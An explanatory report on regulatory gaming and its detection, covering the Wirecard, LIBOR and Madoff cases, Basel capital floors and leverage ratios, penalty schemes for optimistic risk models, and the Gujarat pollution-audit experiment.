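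In May 2025, the *Journal* reported that the Justice Department had opened a criminal investigation into UnitedHealth. The company attacked the report, but in July it confirmed it was cooperating with an investigation into its Medicare business (The Minnesota Star Tribune, *In a reversal, UnitedHealth says it's cooperating with DOJ investigation*, 2025). UnitedHealth also sued *The Guardian* for defamation over a report on alleged payments to nursing homes. A judge dismissed that suit in July 2026 (Katz, *UnitedHealth Defamation Suit Against The Guardian Investigative Report Dismissed*, 2026). Defending against even an unsuccessful suit takes money and time, and a smaller publication might have dropped the story.

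### Short sellers and Wirecard

A short seller borrows a share, sells it, and later buys one back to return to the lender. If the price falls from €100 to €60, the short seller makes €40, less the cost of borrowing. This profit gives short sellers a direct incentive to look for fraud, but it also rewards anyone who can spread a convincing false rumour. Supervisors therefore have to decide whether a short seller who accuses a company is exposing fraud or making false claims to push the share price down.

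Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, made the wrong choice about Wirecard, a payments company near Munich. The *Financial Times* had been raising questions about Wirecard's accounts since 2015, and in early 2016 short sellers published a report accusing the company of wrongdoing. These doubts persuaded investors only briefly, and Wirecard's shares rose from about €40 to nearly €200 by September 2018, when the company joined Germany's leading share index. Short sellers who held their positions faced losses of more than three times what they had sold the shares for.

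Pav Gill, a former Wirecard lawyer in Singapore, gave the Financial Times internal documents. In January 2019, the newspaper reported that staff in the Singapore office were suspected of forging contracts, and Wirecard's share price fell sharply. On 18 February, BaFin banned new bets against Wirecard shares for two months, saying the price falls threatened confidence in the market. In April, it filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's reporters and several short sellers, on suspicion of market manipulation.

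BaFin suspected that traders had known about critical articles before they appeared. This was legitimate to investigate, but the articles could still have been true, and it was more urgent to find out whether Wirecard had the money it claimed. In October 2019, the *Financial Times* published documents suggesting that much of the company's business was fictitious, and Wirecard hired the accounting firm KPMG to answer the charges. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not verify the disputed revenue. In June, Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist and filed for insolvency. Prosecutors dropped their investigation of the reporters in September.

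The *Financial Times* reported after Wirecard's collapse that the company's regular auditor, EY, had for years failed to ask a bank in Singapore directly whether it held the company's money. A letter to the bank could have tested the accusation without anyone having to judge the accusers' motives. The short-selling ban made such a check less likely, because it suggested to investors that the supervisor thought Wirecard was the victim.

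### Outside measurements of LIBOR

Academics and rival firms can sometimes check a number a firm reports against one the firm does not control. The London interbank offered rate, or LIBOR, was an average of the interest rates at which large banks said they could borrow from one another. Lenders around the world used it to set payments on mortgages, company loans and derivatives. In 2008, 16 banks each submitted a daily estimate for the dollar rate. The organisers discarded the four highest and four lowest and averaged the rest.

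Each bank's estimate of its borrowing costs was public, so a bank that admitted to paying a high rate during the financial crisis risked alarming its lenders. In May 2008, the *Wall Street Journal* compared the banks' estimates with the price of insurance against their default. If investors think a bank is more likely to fail, both its borrowing costs and the price of this insurance should rise. Several banks' estimates had lagged behind the insurance prices, and Citigroup's was on average 0.87 percentage points below the level those prices implied.

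The comparison could not prove that anyone had lied. Insurance prices also moved strangely during the crisis, and a bank with plenty of deposits might really have been able to borrow cheaply. *LIBOR manipulation?* (2012), by Rosa Abrantes-Metz and colleagues, examined the newspaper's claim and found some anomalies in individual banks' estimates, but no good evidence that the banks had effectively manipulated the one-month dollar rate.

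Investigators later found much stronger evidence in the banks' own messages. In June 2012, Barclays agreed to pay about $450 million to American and British authorities. It had submitted low estimates to protect its reputation during the crisis, and had also changed estimates at the request of traders who stood to profit from a slightly higher or lower rate. The newspaper's comparison had detected signs of the low estimates, but it was of little use for finding the changes made for traders, which were often only a few hundredths of a percentage point, too small to stand out from ordinary differences between banks.

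Academic researchers have their own reasons to look for gaming, but they often need confidential data and may take years to publish. The agencies that supply the data usually forbid them to name individual firms. The researchers who studied German banks' default estimates could show supervisors that there was a problem, but could not tell the public which banks were responsible. The researchers who tested Volkswagen's cars had an advantage here, because anyone can rent a car and measure its exhaust.

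### False tips and retaliation

Supervisors receive far more accusations than they can investigate. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in the 2025 fiscal year, of which some 12,000 came from two people. The rest amount to about 60 tips every working day. The agency also turned down award claims from 275 people and barred five from the programme for making frivolous claims.

These figures show that sorting tips is expensive, but not that rewards make it so. Someone who sends thousands of useless tips has little chance of being paid for them. Dyck and colleagues found in 2007 that rewards for exposing fraud against the government helped bring cases to light without increasing frivolous suits. But claiming those rewards required filing a lawsuit, which takes more effort than sending the SEC a tip, so the finding may not apply to every reward programme.

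There is better evidence that people who report fraud suffer for it. Of the employees Dyck and colleagues could name, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost important responsibilities. That figure excludes the 45% of all employees who exposed a fraud but stayed anonymous. The sample is small, with about 26 employees in all, and the findings rely partly on the employees' own accounts. They probably understate the danger, because people who expected worse treatment would have kept quiet. The researchers could detect no effect from new legal protections for whistleblowers in 2002.

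Auditors also had reason to stay silent. Half of those who exposed a fraud lost the client soon afterwards, compared with about 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came out another way. Rewards can compensate employees for the risks of reporting. Successful whistleblowers under the False Claims Act in this sample received $46.7 million on average, but most people who report misconduct receive nothing.

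### Why supervisors did not act on what they knew

Rewards only help if someone follows up on the information. Harry Markopolos, who worked for a rival investment firm in Boston, repeatedly told the SEC that the fund manager Bernard Madoff was a fraud. Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, in which he used other investors' money to repay those who wanted to withdraw.

Markopolos's employer asked him to copy Madoff's strategy, and he found that it could not produce the reported returns. One fund that invested with Madoff had reported only seven losing months in more than 14 years. The strategy relied on options to limit losses, but the exchange did not have enough of these options to cover the amount of money Madoff claimed to manage. Markopolos first took his concerns to the SEC in 2000, and in 2005 he sent it a long list of warning signs titled *The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud*.

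A 2009 report by the SEC's inspector general found that the agency had received six substantial complaints about Madoff's business between 1992 and 2008, and had carried out three examinations and two investigations. At one point, two of its offices were examining him at the same time and didn't know it until he told them. Staff caught him in contradictions but often accepted his explanations. In 2006, he gave investigators his account number at the central depository for American shares, but they did not ask the depository whether the shares were there. The investigation ended with Madoff agreeing to register as an investment adviser.

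Part of the explanation is inexperience, since many of the staff did not understand Madoff's supposed strategy. They also distrusted Markopolos because he was a competitor who might want a reward and had never worked for Madoff or invested with him, while Madoff was a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock exchange. As with Wirecard, officials gave too much weight to who was making the accusation, when they could have asked an outside institution whether the assets existed. In December 2008, when investors asked to withdraw more money than he had, Madoff confessed to his sons, who reported him.

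Officials may also hesitate to act on a tip because a powerful firm will complain immediately if the tip is false, while the consequences of ignoring a true one may not appear for years. In April 2008, a Barclays employee told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that Barclays was not submitting honest LIBOR estimates. That June, the New York Fed sent the Bank of England suggestions for improving LIBOR, but banks continued to set the rate by much the same method for years.

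Failing to act can also weaken a later case. UnitedHealth executives described their chart reviews to Medicare officials at a meeting in April 2014. Medicare was then considering a rule to restrict such reviews but backed down after what one official called an "uproar" from the industry, according to KFF Health News. Segal later relied on that meeting when she recommended that the company win. She wrote that UnitedHealth could not have deceived the government about a practice the government already knew about.

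## Floors, simple ratios and checks across banks

Exposing a bank that understates its risk can take years and often depends on an insider. Regulators have also tried to make understatement less profitable by limiting how far a bank's own estimates can reduce the capital it must hold.

### The output floor

The Basel Committee agreed on an output floor in December 2017. A bank that uses internal models must also calculate its risk-weighted assets (RWA) by the regulator's standard method, and then use

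RWA = max( RWA from internal models, 72.5% × RWA from the standard method ).

For example, if a bank has standard RWA of €100 billion and its models give €55 billion, it must use the floor of €72.5 billion, which raises its capital requirement by 32%. Adjusting its models to give €45 billion would not reduce that requirement, and correcting estimates that were too low would not increase it as long as the modelled total stays below €72.5 billion.

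Above the floor, banks still have an incentive to underestimate risk. A bank whose honest estimate is €95 billion can cut its requirement by almost a quarter by lowering its estimate to the floor of €72.5 billion. The floor also applies only to the bank's total, so a higher estimate for one portfolio can offset a very low estimate for another. Suppose a bank's models give €20 billion for company loans and €60 billion for everything else, and the standard figure is €50 billion for each. The total of €80 billion is above the €72.5 billion floor, so the bank can use the €20 billion estimate even though it is only 40% of the standard figure for company loans.

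The German loans that Behn and colleagues studied give a rough idea of how much missing capital a floor might restore. The banks' reported default probabilities implied €45.6 billion of capital, and actual defaults implied €80.3 billion. If the standard method had also given €80.3 billion, a 72.5% floor would have required €58.2 billion, closing a little over a third of the gap.

The floor also penalizes banks whose low risk estimates are correct. Once it applies, a new company loan counts at 72.5% of its standard risk weight, however safe the borrower is. If strong and weak companies have the same standard weight, the bank has the same reason to prefer the weak one as it had under Basel I.

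### The leverage ratio

Under the Basel leverage ratio, a bank needs Tier 1 capital of at least 3% of its total exposures, whatever their risk weights. The risk-based Tier 1 requirement is 8.5% of risk-weighted assets, made up of a 6% minimum and a 2.5% buffer.

The table compares two banks with €100 billion of exposures each. The low-risk bank has €25 billion of government bonds, with a standard weight of zero, and €75 billion of mortgages, with an average standard weight of 40%. The high-risk bank is the one from the first example, which lends to companies.

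| | Low-risk bank | High-risk bank |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RWA | €30 billion | €100 billion |
| RWA from internal models | €15 billion | €55 billion |
| Capital needed under the models alone | €1.28 billion | €4.68 billion |
| Capital needed under the output floor | €1.85 billion | €6.16 billion |
| Capital needed under the leverage ratio | €3.00 billion | €3.00 billion |
| Limit that binds | Leverage ratio | Output floor |

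The leverage ratio binds whenever the risk-weighted assets a bank must use are less than about 35% of its exposures. The low-risk bank then gains nothing by understating its risk, because its risk estimates no longer affect its capital requirement.

But the low-risk bank does have a reason to take more risk. It could replace almost €19 billion of its government bonds with company loans, without needing extra capital, before its risk-based requirement reached €3 billion. In his speech *Holistic Capital Review*, Barr (2023), then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, described the leverage ratio as a useful floor under the risk-based rules, but warned that a bank for which it is the tightest limit may drop safe, low-return business for something riskier.

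In *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability*, Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang looked for this effect among European banks. Banks with low leverage ratios took somewhat more risk after regulators announced the requirement, but the extra capital they raised more than offset that risk. The incentive is therefore real but seems to have been modest, at least where risk-based requirements also applied.

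### Minimum inputs

The Basel Committee also set limits on individual estimates. A bank must put a company's probability of default (PD) at 0.05% or more, up from 0.03% under Basel II. If it estimates its own losses after default on an unsecured company loan, the estimate must be at least 25% of the debt. For companies with revenue above €500 million, it can no longer use its own loss estimates and must use the regulator's figure.

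An input floor applies to every loan, so a cautious estimate in one portfolio can't offset an optimistic one in another. It is most useful for the safest borrowers, whose defaults are too rare to show whether a PD of 0.03% is right. But the minimum is low. If the borrower on the €100 million loan used earlier to illustrate the risk-weight formula has a true PD of 0.5%, a bank that enters 0.05% lowers the risk weight from 69.6% to 19.7%. This cuts required capital by €4 million without breaking any limit.

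### The same portfolio in every bank's model

To separate differences between banks' models from differences between their loans, supervisors can have every bank run the same hypothetical portfolio through its own model. Any difference in the results must then come from the models or from how supervisors have treated them.

In 2013, the Basel Committee compared the capital that banks calculated for the same trading portfolios. For the most diversified portfolio, the results ranged from about €13 million to about €34 million. Supervisors caused part of the gap by setting different multipliers for different banks.

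EU law now requires supervisors to compare banks' models at least once a year and investigate those whose results diverge widely. Because every bank assesses the same assets for this comparison, a bank can no longer defend an unusually low figure by saying that its assets are safer. The supervisor can decide which models to examine first without knowing the true risk.

The comparison fails if all the banks are too optimistic by a similar amount, since none will stand out. It can also make shared optimism more likely, because a bank that wants to avoid attention has a reason to move towards the average, and a cautious bank could do so by lowering its risk estimates. The EU's lawmakers foresaw the danger and told supervisors not to respond in ways that encourage herd behaviour or a single preferred method.

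Banks also have no soft information about hypothetical borrowers, so a bank that leaves bad news about its real customers out of its estimates would still get a normal result in the exercise.

### The ECB's review of internal models

The European Central Bank (ECB) examined banks' models directly in its targeted review of internal models, which involved 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. It used common methods across countries whose national supervisors had approved models by different standards. In 2021 it reported more than 5,000 shortcomings. Some banks had calculated long-run default rates from unsuitable data, and many had not checked their own models thoroughly enough.

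The ECB let banks keep using the models if they corrected the faults, and in many cases made them hold more capital until they did. The review raised risk-weighted assets (RWA) by about €275 billion, or 12% of the RWA the models covered. At a capital requirement of 8% of RWA, that is €22 billion of capital.

The review shows that the models national supervisors had approved were, taken together, too lenient by the ECB's standards. Finding this out took several years and a large staff, and banks have kept changing their models since. The 12% is not an estimate of how much banks had been gaming the rules. Some of it was a margin for missing data, which an honest bank might also lack, and the inspectors were not trying to establish motives. Because they were examining models, they also had little chance of noticing soft information that banks had left out.

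### The dog and the frisbee

Some critics think supervisors should stop trying to perfect the models and rely on simpler rules. Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros made the best-known case for this in *The dog and the frisbee*, a 2012 speech at a central bankers' conference. A dog can catch a frisbee without calculating wind speed or rotation, by running so that the angle of its gaze stays roughly constant. Haldane and Madouros argued that simple rules can also do better than complex models in finance, because a model with many parameters and few crises to learn from will fit chance patterns in past data.

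They tested the idea on about 100 large banks, using figures from the end of 2006. The banks' leverage ratios helped to distinguish those that later failed from those that survived. Their risk-weighted ratios did much worse, even though regulators had spent years making risk weights more precise. But few regulators had been using the leverage ratio as a binding limit for these banks, and Goodhart's law suggests that it may become a poorer guide if they do.

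Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer had given a different reason for simple rules in *A Reason for Quantity Regulation* (2001), a paper on regulation in general. A tax that rises with the harm done is better in theory than a crude ban, but the ban may achieve more where firms can hide or dispute how much harm they do. An inspector can see whether a shop is open on a Sunday much more easily than how much it has sold.

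This argument applies well to bank capital. A supervisor can check a bank's total exposures against its accounts, but has almost nothing to check a PD of 0.1% against. The argument also explains why the choice need not be the same for every kind of risk, since some estimates are easier to verify than others.

### What simple rules leave unsolved

The economist Jean-Edouard Colliard argues that floors and leverage ratios don't address the underlying problem, that a bank chooses its model out of the supervisor's sight. Two banks might both report €55 billion, one because its portfolio is safe and the other because it tried ten models and submitted the lowest result. A floor of €72.5 billion makes the first hold too much capital, may still leave the second with too little, and doesn't help the supervisor tell them apart. Colliard would instead penalise banks whose models prove too optimistic.

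He is right about what the limits fail to reveal, but they can still be worth having. Regulators need evidence that a model was wrong before they can penalize a bank for it, and for safe borrowers that evidence may take a decade to collect. A floor limits the damage while they collect it.

Standard formulas can also be wrong or create unintended incentives. The capital surcharge on the largest US banks depends partly on their short-term borrowing as a share of RWA. Staff say in the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026) that this encourages banks to hold riskier assets, because a larger RWA figure lowers that share. A federal bank regulator quoted by Banking Dive doubts that a complex standard formula can accurately measure operational risk, which is the risk of losses from events such as fraud and lawsuits.

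In 2023 Barr supported measuring risk in several ways at once, because such a framework "is harder for banks to game." A bank that understates its risk still has to meet the leverage ratio, and one that takes more risk to make the most of its leverage ratio will raise its risk-weighted requirement. Using several measures also makes the rulebook longer, which was part of Haldane's complaint.

### The American proposals of 2023 and 2026

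In 2023, the three federal banking agencies proposed to stop banks with at least $100 billion of assets from using internal models for credit risk and operational risk (Federal Register, *Regulatory Capital Rule*, 2023). These banks could have kept their models for market risk, subject to stricter approval and an output floor.

Barr gave three reasons for dropping the credit models. Banks had tended to underestimate credit risk because doing so lowered their capital requirements, defaults were often too rare to test the models properly, and different banks' estimates for similar loans varied widely. He said market-risk models were easier to validate because they use daily data and the outcomes are usually known soon afterwards.

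The proposal met strong opposition and never became a final rule. R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026), which argues for lower requirements, says the proposal would have raised the largest banks' requirements by about 19% and that it drew more than 350 comment letters. In March 2026, under Barr's successor Michelle Bowman, the agencies replaced it with new proposals.

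These proposals would also abolish internal models for credit risk. Bowman (2026), in *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals*, called this the most significant departure from the international standard and said it leaves American banks with higher capital charges than their foreign competitors. The largest American banks now calculate their requirements with both the standard method and their own models, and must meet the stricter result (Holland & Knight, 2026). For most of them, the standard method already gives the stricter result, according to Jones Day's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul Of Capital Framework Part I* (2026), so abolishing the models may change less than it seems to.

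The proposal would also leave some room for a bank's own judgement. American law does not allow risk weights to depend on outside credit ratings, so the proposal relies on the bank's assessment of whether a company is investment grade. Loans to investment-grade companies would get a risk weight of 65%, compared with a flat 100% under the current standard method. The agencies expect about 53% of the largest banks' on-balance-sheet company loans to qualify. With a capital requirement of 8%, moving a $100 million loan from 100% to 65% reduces the capital required by $2.8 million, so banks will have a reason to be generous when assessing borrowers near the boundary. But they gain nothing by exaggerating the quality of a borrower that clearly qualifies, and a supervisor has only one yes-or-no judgement to check for each borrower.

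### Market-risk models and the missing floor

The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would let the largest American banks keep using internal models to set their capital requirements only for market risk. The agencies justify this exception much as Barr did in 2023, by pointing to the frequent data available to test the models. The proposals would also replace value-at-risk with expected shortfall and provide a standard method for banks whose models are not good enough.

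But the agencies dropped the output floor that had accompanied these models in 2023. They would instead make the standard method a cap, so a bank would never need more capital for market risk than that method requires.

| Rule | RWA if the model gives 55 | RWA if the model gives 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter of the two results | 100 | 120 |
| Output floor of 72.5% | 72.5 | 120 |
| Standard method as a cap | 55 | 100 |

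With a cap, the bank's capital requirement is the lower of its model's result and the standard requirement, and there is no limit on how far a low model estimate can reduce it. Regulators therefore rely more on backtesting and on the supervisors who approve the models, although banks with little capital have under-reported their trading risk despite both.

Barr, who remained a Federal Reserve governor, voted against the proposals. In *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals*, Barr (2026) warned that rejecting the floor would encourage other countries to do the same. He also pointed out that the Federal Reserve had cut its supervisory staff by more than 30%. That cut makes it harder to defend a system that depends on checking models.

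The proposals would reduce the largest banks' main capital requirement by 2.4%, or by 4.8% together with planned changes to the stress tests. Jones Day reports that the new risk weights alone would raise the requirement by about 1.4%, but that cuts to the surcharge for the largest banks more than offset this. The reduction therefore does not come from abolishing the credit models. Federal Reserve staff told the board that banks would remain strong and that the chance of failures would rise by an "immaterial amount".

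The agencies had already weakened the leverage ratio. In November 2025, they completed a rule that lowered the requirement for the largest American bank groups from 5% to 3% plus half of an international surcharge for each bank's importance to the financial system. Supporters said the old ratio discouraged banks from holding and trading safe government bonds. A dissent published by the Federal Reserve (2025) predicted that banks would pay much of the freed capital to shareholders. In October 2026, Bowman said that banks were using the extra room to hold more government bonds (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function*). Both could be true, since the rule does not restrict how banks use the capital.

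The two changes reinforce each other. While the leverage ratio is the tighter limit, cutting risk weights doesn't change how much capital a bank needs, so relaxing the ratio lets the cut take effect. Barr calculated that the March proposals would lower Tier 1 requirements for the largest banks' deposit-taking subsidiaries by 2.3 percentage points more than they would have under the old leverage rule. Money and Banking's *Courting Crisis*, which argues against the cuts, predicts that banks' actual leverage ratios will fall as well.

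The March proposals were still not final at the start of December 2026. Bowman told Congress on 1 December that she expected the Federal Reserve to vote on them that month (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*). In May, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) reported that the proposal had no compliance deadline, which made it harder for banks' risk teams to get money for the work.

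### Timing in the EU and the UK

The EU and the UK have kept internal models for credit risk and rely on the output floor to limit them. The EU applied most of the new rules from January 2025. Its floor started at 50%, rose to 55% in 2026 and will reach 72.5% in 2030. Some mortgages and companies without credit ratings get concessions until the end of 2032. By the middle of 2025, the EU had twice postponed its new market-risk rules, most recently to January 2027, partly because it did not know what the United States would do.

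The UK starts in January 2027 with a floor of 60%, also rising to 72.5% in 2030. Its Prudential Regulation Authority has delayed the new internal models for market risk until 2028. In the EU, the floor in 2026 was exactly €55 billion for the bank whose models give €55 billion against a standard figure of €100 billion, so it needed no extra capital. Its RWA would rise to €60 billion in 2027 and reach €72.5 billion only in 2030, 13 years after the Basel Committee agreed on the floor.

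## Penalties, audits and resident examiners

Floors and leverage ratios limit what a bank gains by understating its risk, but they often leave some gain. A regulator can also try to make honest reporting more profitable than understatement. It can penalize a bank whose estimate proves too low, or it can improve the checking of estimates by changing who pays the auditors or stationing its own staff inside the bank.

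### Penalties for models that prove too optimistic

Colliard (2015), in *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, treats the right risk model as a secret that the regulator must induce the bank to reveal. Several models are plausible and the bank knows which is right. Call that one s, with a higher s meaning riskier loans. The bank reports a model s′, and the regulator sets its capital requirement accordingly. A share t of the borrowers then defaults, and the bank pays a penalty T(s′, t), which depends on both its report and the outcome. Misreporting also costs the bank c(s′, s), since it takes effort to persuade a supervisor that a wrong model is right. The bank tells the truth if, for every other model s′ it could report,

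π(s, s) − E[T(s, t)] ≥ π(s′, s) − E[T(s′, t)] − c(s′, s).

Here π(s′, s) is the expected profit, before penalties, of a bank that reports s′ when s is true, and E is the average over the default rates that the true model predicts.

Suppose a bank saves €8 million by reporting the safer of two risk models. It has a 2% chance of heavy losses if that model is right and a 10% chance if the riskier one is. The regulator charges €100 million to any bank that reported the safer model and then lost heavily. The expected penalty is €2 million for an honest low-risk bank and €10 million for a misreporting bank, so only the honest bank gains by reporting the safer model, and the regulator doesn't need to know which bank is which. Colliard shows that when the models' predictions differ enough, such penalties can produce the same capital requirements that a fully informed regulator would set.

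They fail when the models differ only about rare, extreme losses, because a bankrupt bank cannot pay. If deposits pay no interest and defaulted loans return nothing, a bank in Colliard's model fails once the default rate exceeds

θ = 1 − (1 − α) / (1 + i),

where α is its capital as a share of its loans and i is the interest rate on them. With i at 3%, a bank with 8% capital survives a default rate of up to 10.7%, and a bank with 5% capital survives up to 7.8%. Now suppose the two models agree about every default rate below 9%. A bank that falsely reports the safer model, and so holds only 5%, goes bankrupt before the default rate reaches a level that would count against its model.

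Colliard considers several ways to discourage banks from understating their risk. The regulator could make every bank hold enough capital to survive until it can be punished, but safe banks would then lend too little. It could let banks that report high risk keep extra profit. Or it could rescue failing banks that had reported high risk and let the shareholders of other failing banks lose everything. The rescue works best in the model, but a government would have to promise in advance to pay the shareholders of failed banks, which few voters would accept.

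The model also gives a new reason to worry about leverage ratios. When the ratio forces safe banks to lend less, interest rates rise, so riskier banks that the ratio does not constrain have more to gain from understating their risk and lending more. Colliard derives this effect from the model but does not measure it.

### A bank that names its own maximum loss

The Federal Reserve Board's *Capital Requirements for Market Risk* (1995) asked for comments on a penalty scheme called pre-commitment. A bank would choose how much capital to hold for trading and commit to keeping its trading losses below that amount over a set period, such as three or six months. If it lost more, it would face a fine, a higher capital requirement or limits on its trading. The scheme would spare the supervisor from having to validate the bank's model. It would also let the bank allow for things that no model captures,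 such as how fast its managers would cut a losing position.

Kupiec and O'Brien (1997), in *The Pre-Commitment Approach*, worked out the incentives. In their version, a solvent bank pays

penalty = ρ × max( loss − commitment, 0 ),

where ρ is a rate that the regulator sets. A bank that commits €50 million and loses €80 million pays ρ × €30 million. Committing one more euro costs the bank k, the extra return that shareholders demand over lenders, and saves it ρ whenever the loss exceeds the commitment. A bank that expects to survive therefore raises its commitment until

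k = ρ × (chance that the loss exceeds the commitment).

If ρ is 1 and k is 1% a quarter, the bank accepts a 1% chance of a breach. If its quarterly results are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of €20 million, it commits €47 million. A second bank with the same portfolio but a k of 3% accepts a 3% chance and commits €38 million. To get equal protection from both, the regulator would have to charge the second bank three times the penalty rate, but it does not know either bank's k.

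In *Commentary*, a response to several papers on the scheme, Federal Reserve official Parkinson (1998) called this the fundamental problem. The right penalty depends on each bank's cost of capital and investment opportunities, which regulators cannot find out. Kupiec and O'Brien had already come to the same view.

Ten large banks tried pre-commitment for a year from October 1996. *Pilot Exercise* (Considine, 1998) reports that they generally committed much less capital than the internal-models rule would have required and that none lost more than its commitment. The banks concluded that pre-commitment was a viable alternative. Parkinson replied that none of them had lost money in any of the four quarters, so they would have passed with a commitment of zero. The banks also wanted public disclosure to be the only penalty for a breach.

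Regulators kept the internal-models rule, with its multiplier for banks that have too many exceptions. Parkinson suggested a compromise in which a bank could commit less capital than that rule required, but would return to the rule, with a higher multiplier, after a breach. The Basel Committee did not adopt that either.

### Whether the multiplier changes what banks report

*Banks' Next Top Model* (Sizova, 2022) tested the penalty multiplier that regulators did adopt, using the 17 banks whose modelling choices Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova had studied. Each further exception in the past year made a bank about 10 percentage points less likely to revise its model, and about 4 points less likely to switch to a stricter one. If the multiplier worked as intended, banks with many exceptions should have been more likely to revise their models.

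To isolate the effect of exceptions, Sizova used only the variation in exceptions that came from market volatility and supervisors' legal powers. This assumes that neither affects model changes in any other way, which is doubtful because a supervisor with more powers can demand a new model. The estimates are better evidence that the multiplier failed to prompt improvements than that exceptions discouraged them.

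The penalties were also small. The extra capital averaged about $11 million a quarter, and five of the banks never had to hold any. By contrast, when banks loosened their models, their capital requirements fell by more than $125 million on average. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because the first average includes quarters without a penalty, while the second covers only quarters in which a bank loosened its model. But even Morgan Stanley, which had the highest average penalty, had to hold only about $50 million extra.

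### Why penalties are weakest when capital is scarce

The formula for when misreporting pays, given at the start, assumed that the firm would still exist when the penalty fell due. If v is the chance that it survives until then, the firm misreports when

S > v × p × L / (1 + r)^T.

In the earlier example, misreporting saved the bank €8 million, less than the expected penalty of €9.5 million at a 20% chance of detection. Suppose the bank gets into trouble, and investors now demand a return on its shares 20 percentage points higher than on its debt, instead of 10. The saving doubles to €16 million. If the bank has a 70% chance of surviving the three years, the expected penalty falls to €6.7 million. The saving is now more than twice the expected penalty, although the supervisor and the fine haven't changed.

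In Colliard's model, a highly leveraged bank gains more from each further cut in its capital requirement, because the deposit insurer bears more of the possible loss. This fits the finding of Begley and colleagues that the link between low equity and exceptions was strongest in late 2008. The Federal Reserve Board recognised the problem in 1995, when it asked whether to limit pre-commitment to well-capitalised banks. That limit would exclude the banks most likely to ignore the penalty, but a bank could still become poorly capitalised after joining.

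Supervisors may also waive penalties in a crisis. The Board wanted the right to suspend them after extreme price movements, so that banks would keep trading when markets most needed them. In early 2020, as Sizova notes, supervisors disregarded banks' exceptions from the first shock of the pandemic. That was defensible, since hardly any model could have predicted the shock. But banks that expect the same treatment next time have less reason to prepare for a crisis.

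### The Gujarat audit experiment

Penalties also depend on someone discovering that a report was false. In many industries, that is the job of an auditor whom the firm chooses and pays. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement in Gujarat, India, where a court had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly emissions audit.

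Some auditors under the old system were evidently not taking the measurements for their audits. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but taking the measurements properly would have cost a typical plant's auditor about 40,000. This happened even though the rules looked strict on paper. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could lose it for false reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years running.

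The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers chose about half at random for a new system with four parts:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not refuse.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
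- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the researchers also had engineers back-check plants under the old system, without telling the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of those plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air. The engineers found that 59% did. Most of the false readings were just under the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than a claim of very clean air.

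| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants under the old system | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut such false readings by about 80%, though the table shows that it did not end false reporting. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors moving to the new system.

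Plants under the new system also polluted less. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They had the most to fear, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants. Accurate audits would probably have achieved much less if the regulator had never acted on them.

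Every plant in the new system got the whole package, so the experiment cannot show which part mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. A plant could still bribe its assigned auditor if there were no back-checks, and an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency if assignment were not random.

Gujarat's regulator made random assignment of auditors compulsory in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. India's 2025 national audit rules have weaker safeguards. They forbid auditors to have financial ties to the companies they audit, but let companies hire their own auditors and leave fees to later guidelines, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). Nearly half the posts at the state pollution boards, which would have to act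 on the audits, were vacant.

### Examiners who work inside the bank

A supervisor can send its own staff instead of relying on auditors paid by the firm they audit. At the largest American banks, resident examiners work in or near the bank's offices all year. They can read internal risk reports, question a trader's manager the same day, and learn what the bank's own auditors are worried about. This access gives a supervisor its best chance of seeing the soft information that a bank leaves out of its estimates.

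There is some evidence that supervision works better when supervisors are located near the banks they oversee. In *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, Gopalan, Kalda and Manela found that banks paid out more cash, took on more debt and became more likely to fail after their local supervisory office closed. These were mostly smaller banks that examiners visited periodically, so the study provides little evidence about resident examiners.

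An examiner who stays at one bank may come to see things as the bank does, which economists call capture. A clear case is Riggs Bank in Washington, which held accounts for the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet. A 2004 Senate investigation found that the lead examiner from the OCC, the bank's federal supervisor, had advised against formal action over its weak money-laundering controls and then taken a job at Riggs.

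Capture can happen without a job offer. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. Staff told him that colleagues deferred to the banks and were reluctant to speak up. The New York Fed placed Carmen Segarra, an examiner, at Goldman Sachs in 2011 and dismissed her seven months later. She had secretly recorded meetings in which colleagues seemed anxious not to antagonise the bank. She said she was dismissed for refusing to soften a finding, which the New York Fed denied. Such accounts show how capture can happen but not how common it is. Supervisors also fail for other reasons. The OCC seems to have missed the London Whale mainly because it thought the desk was safe.

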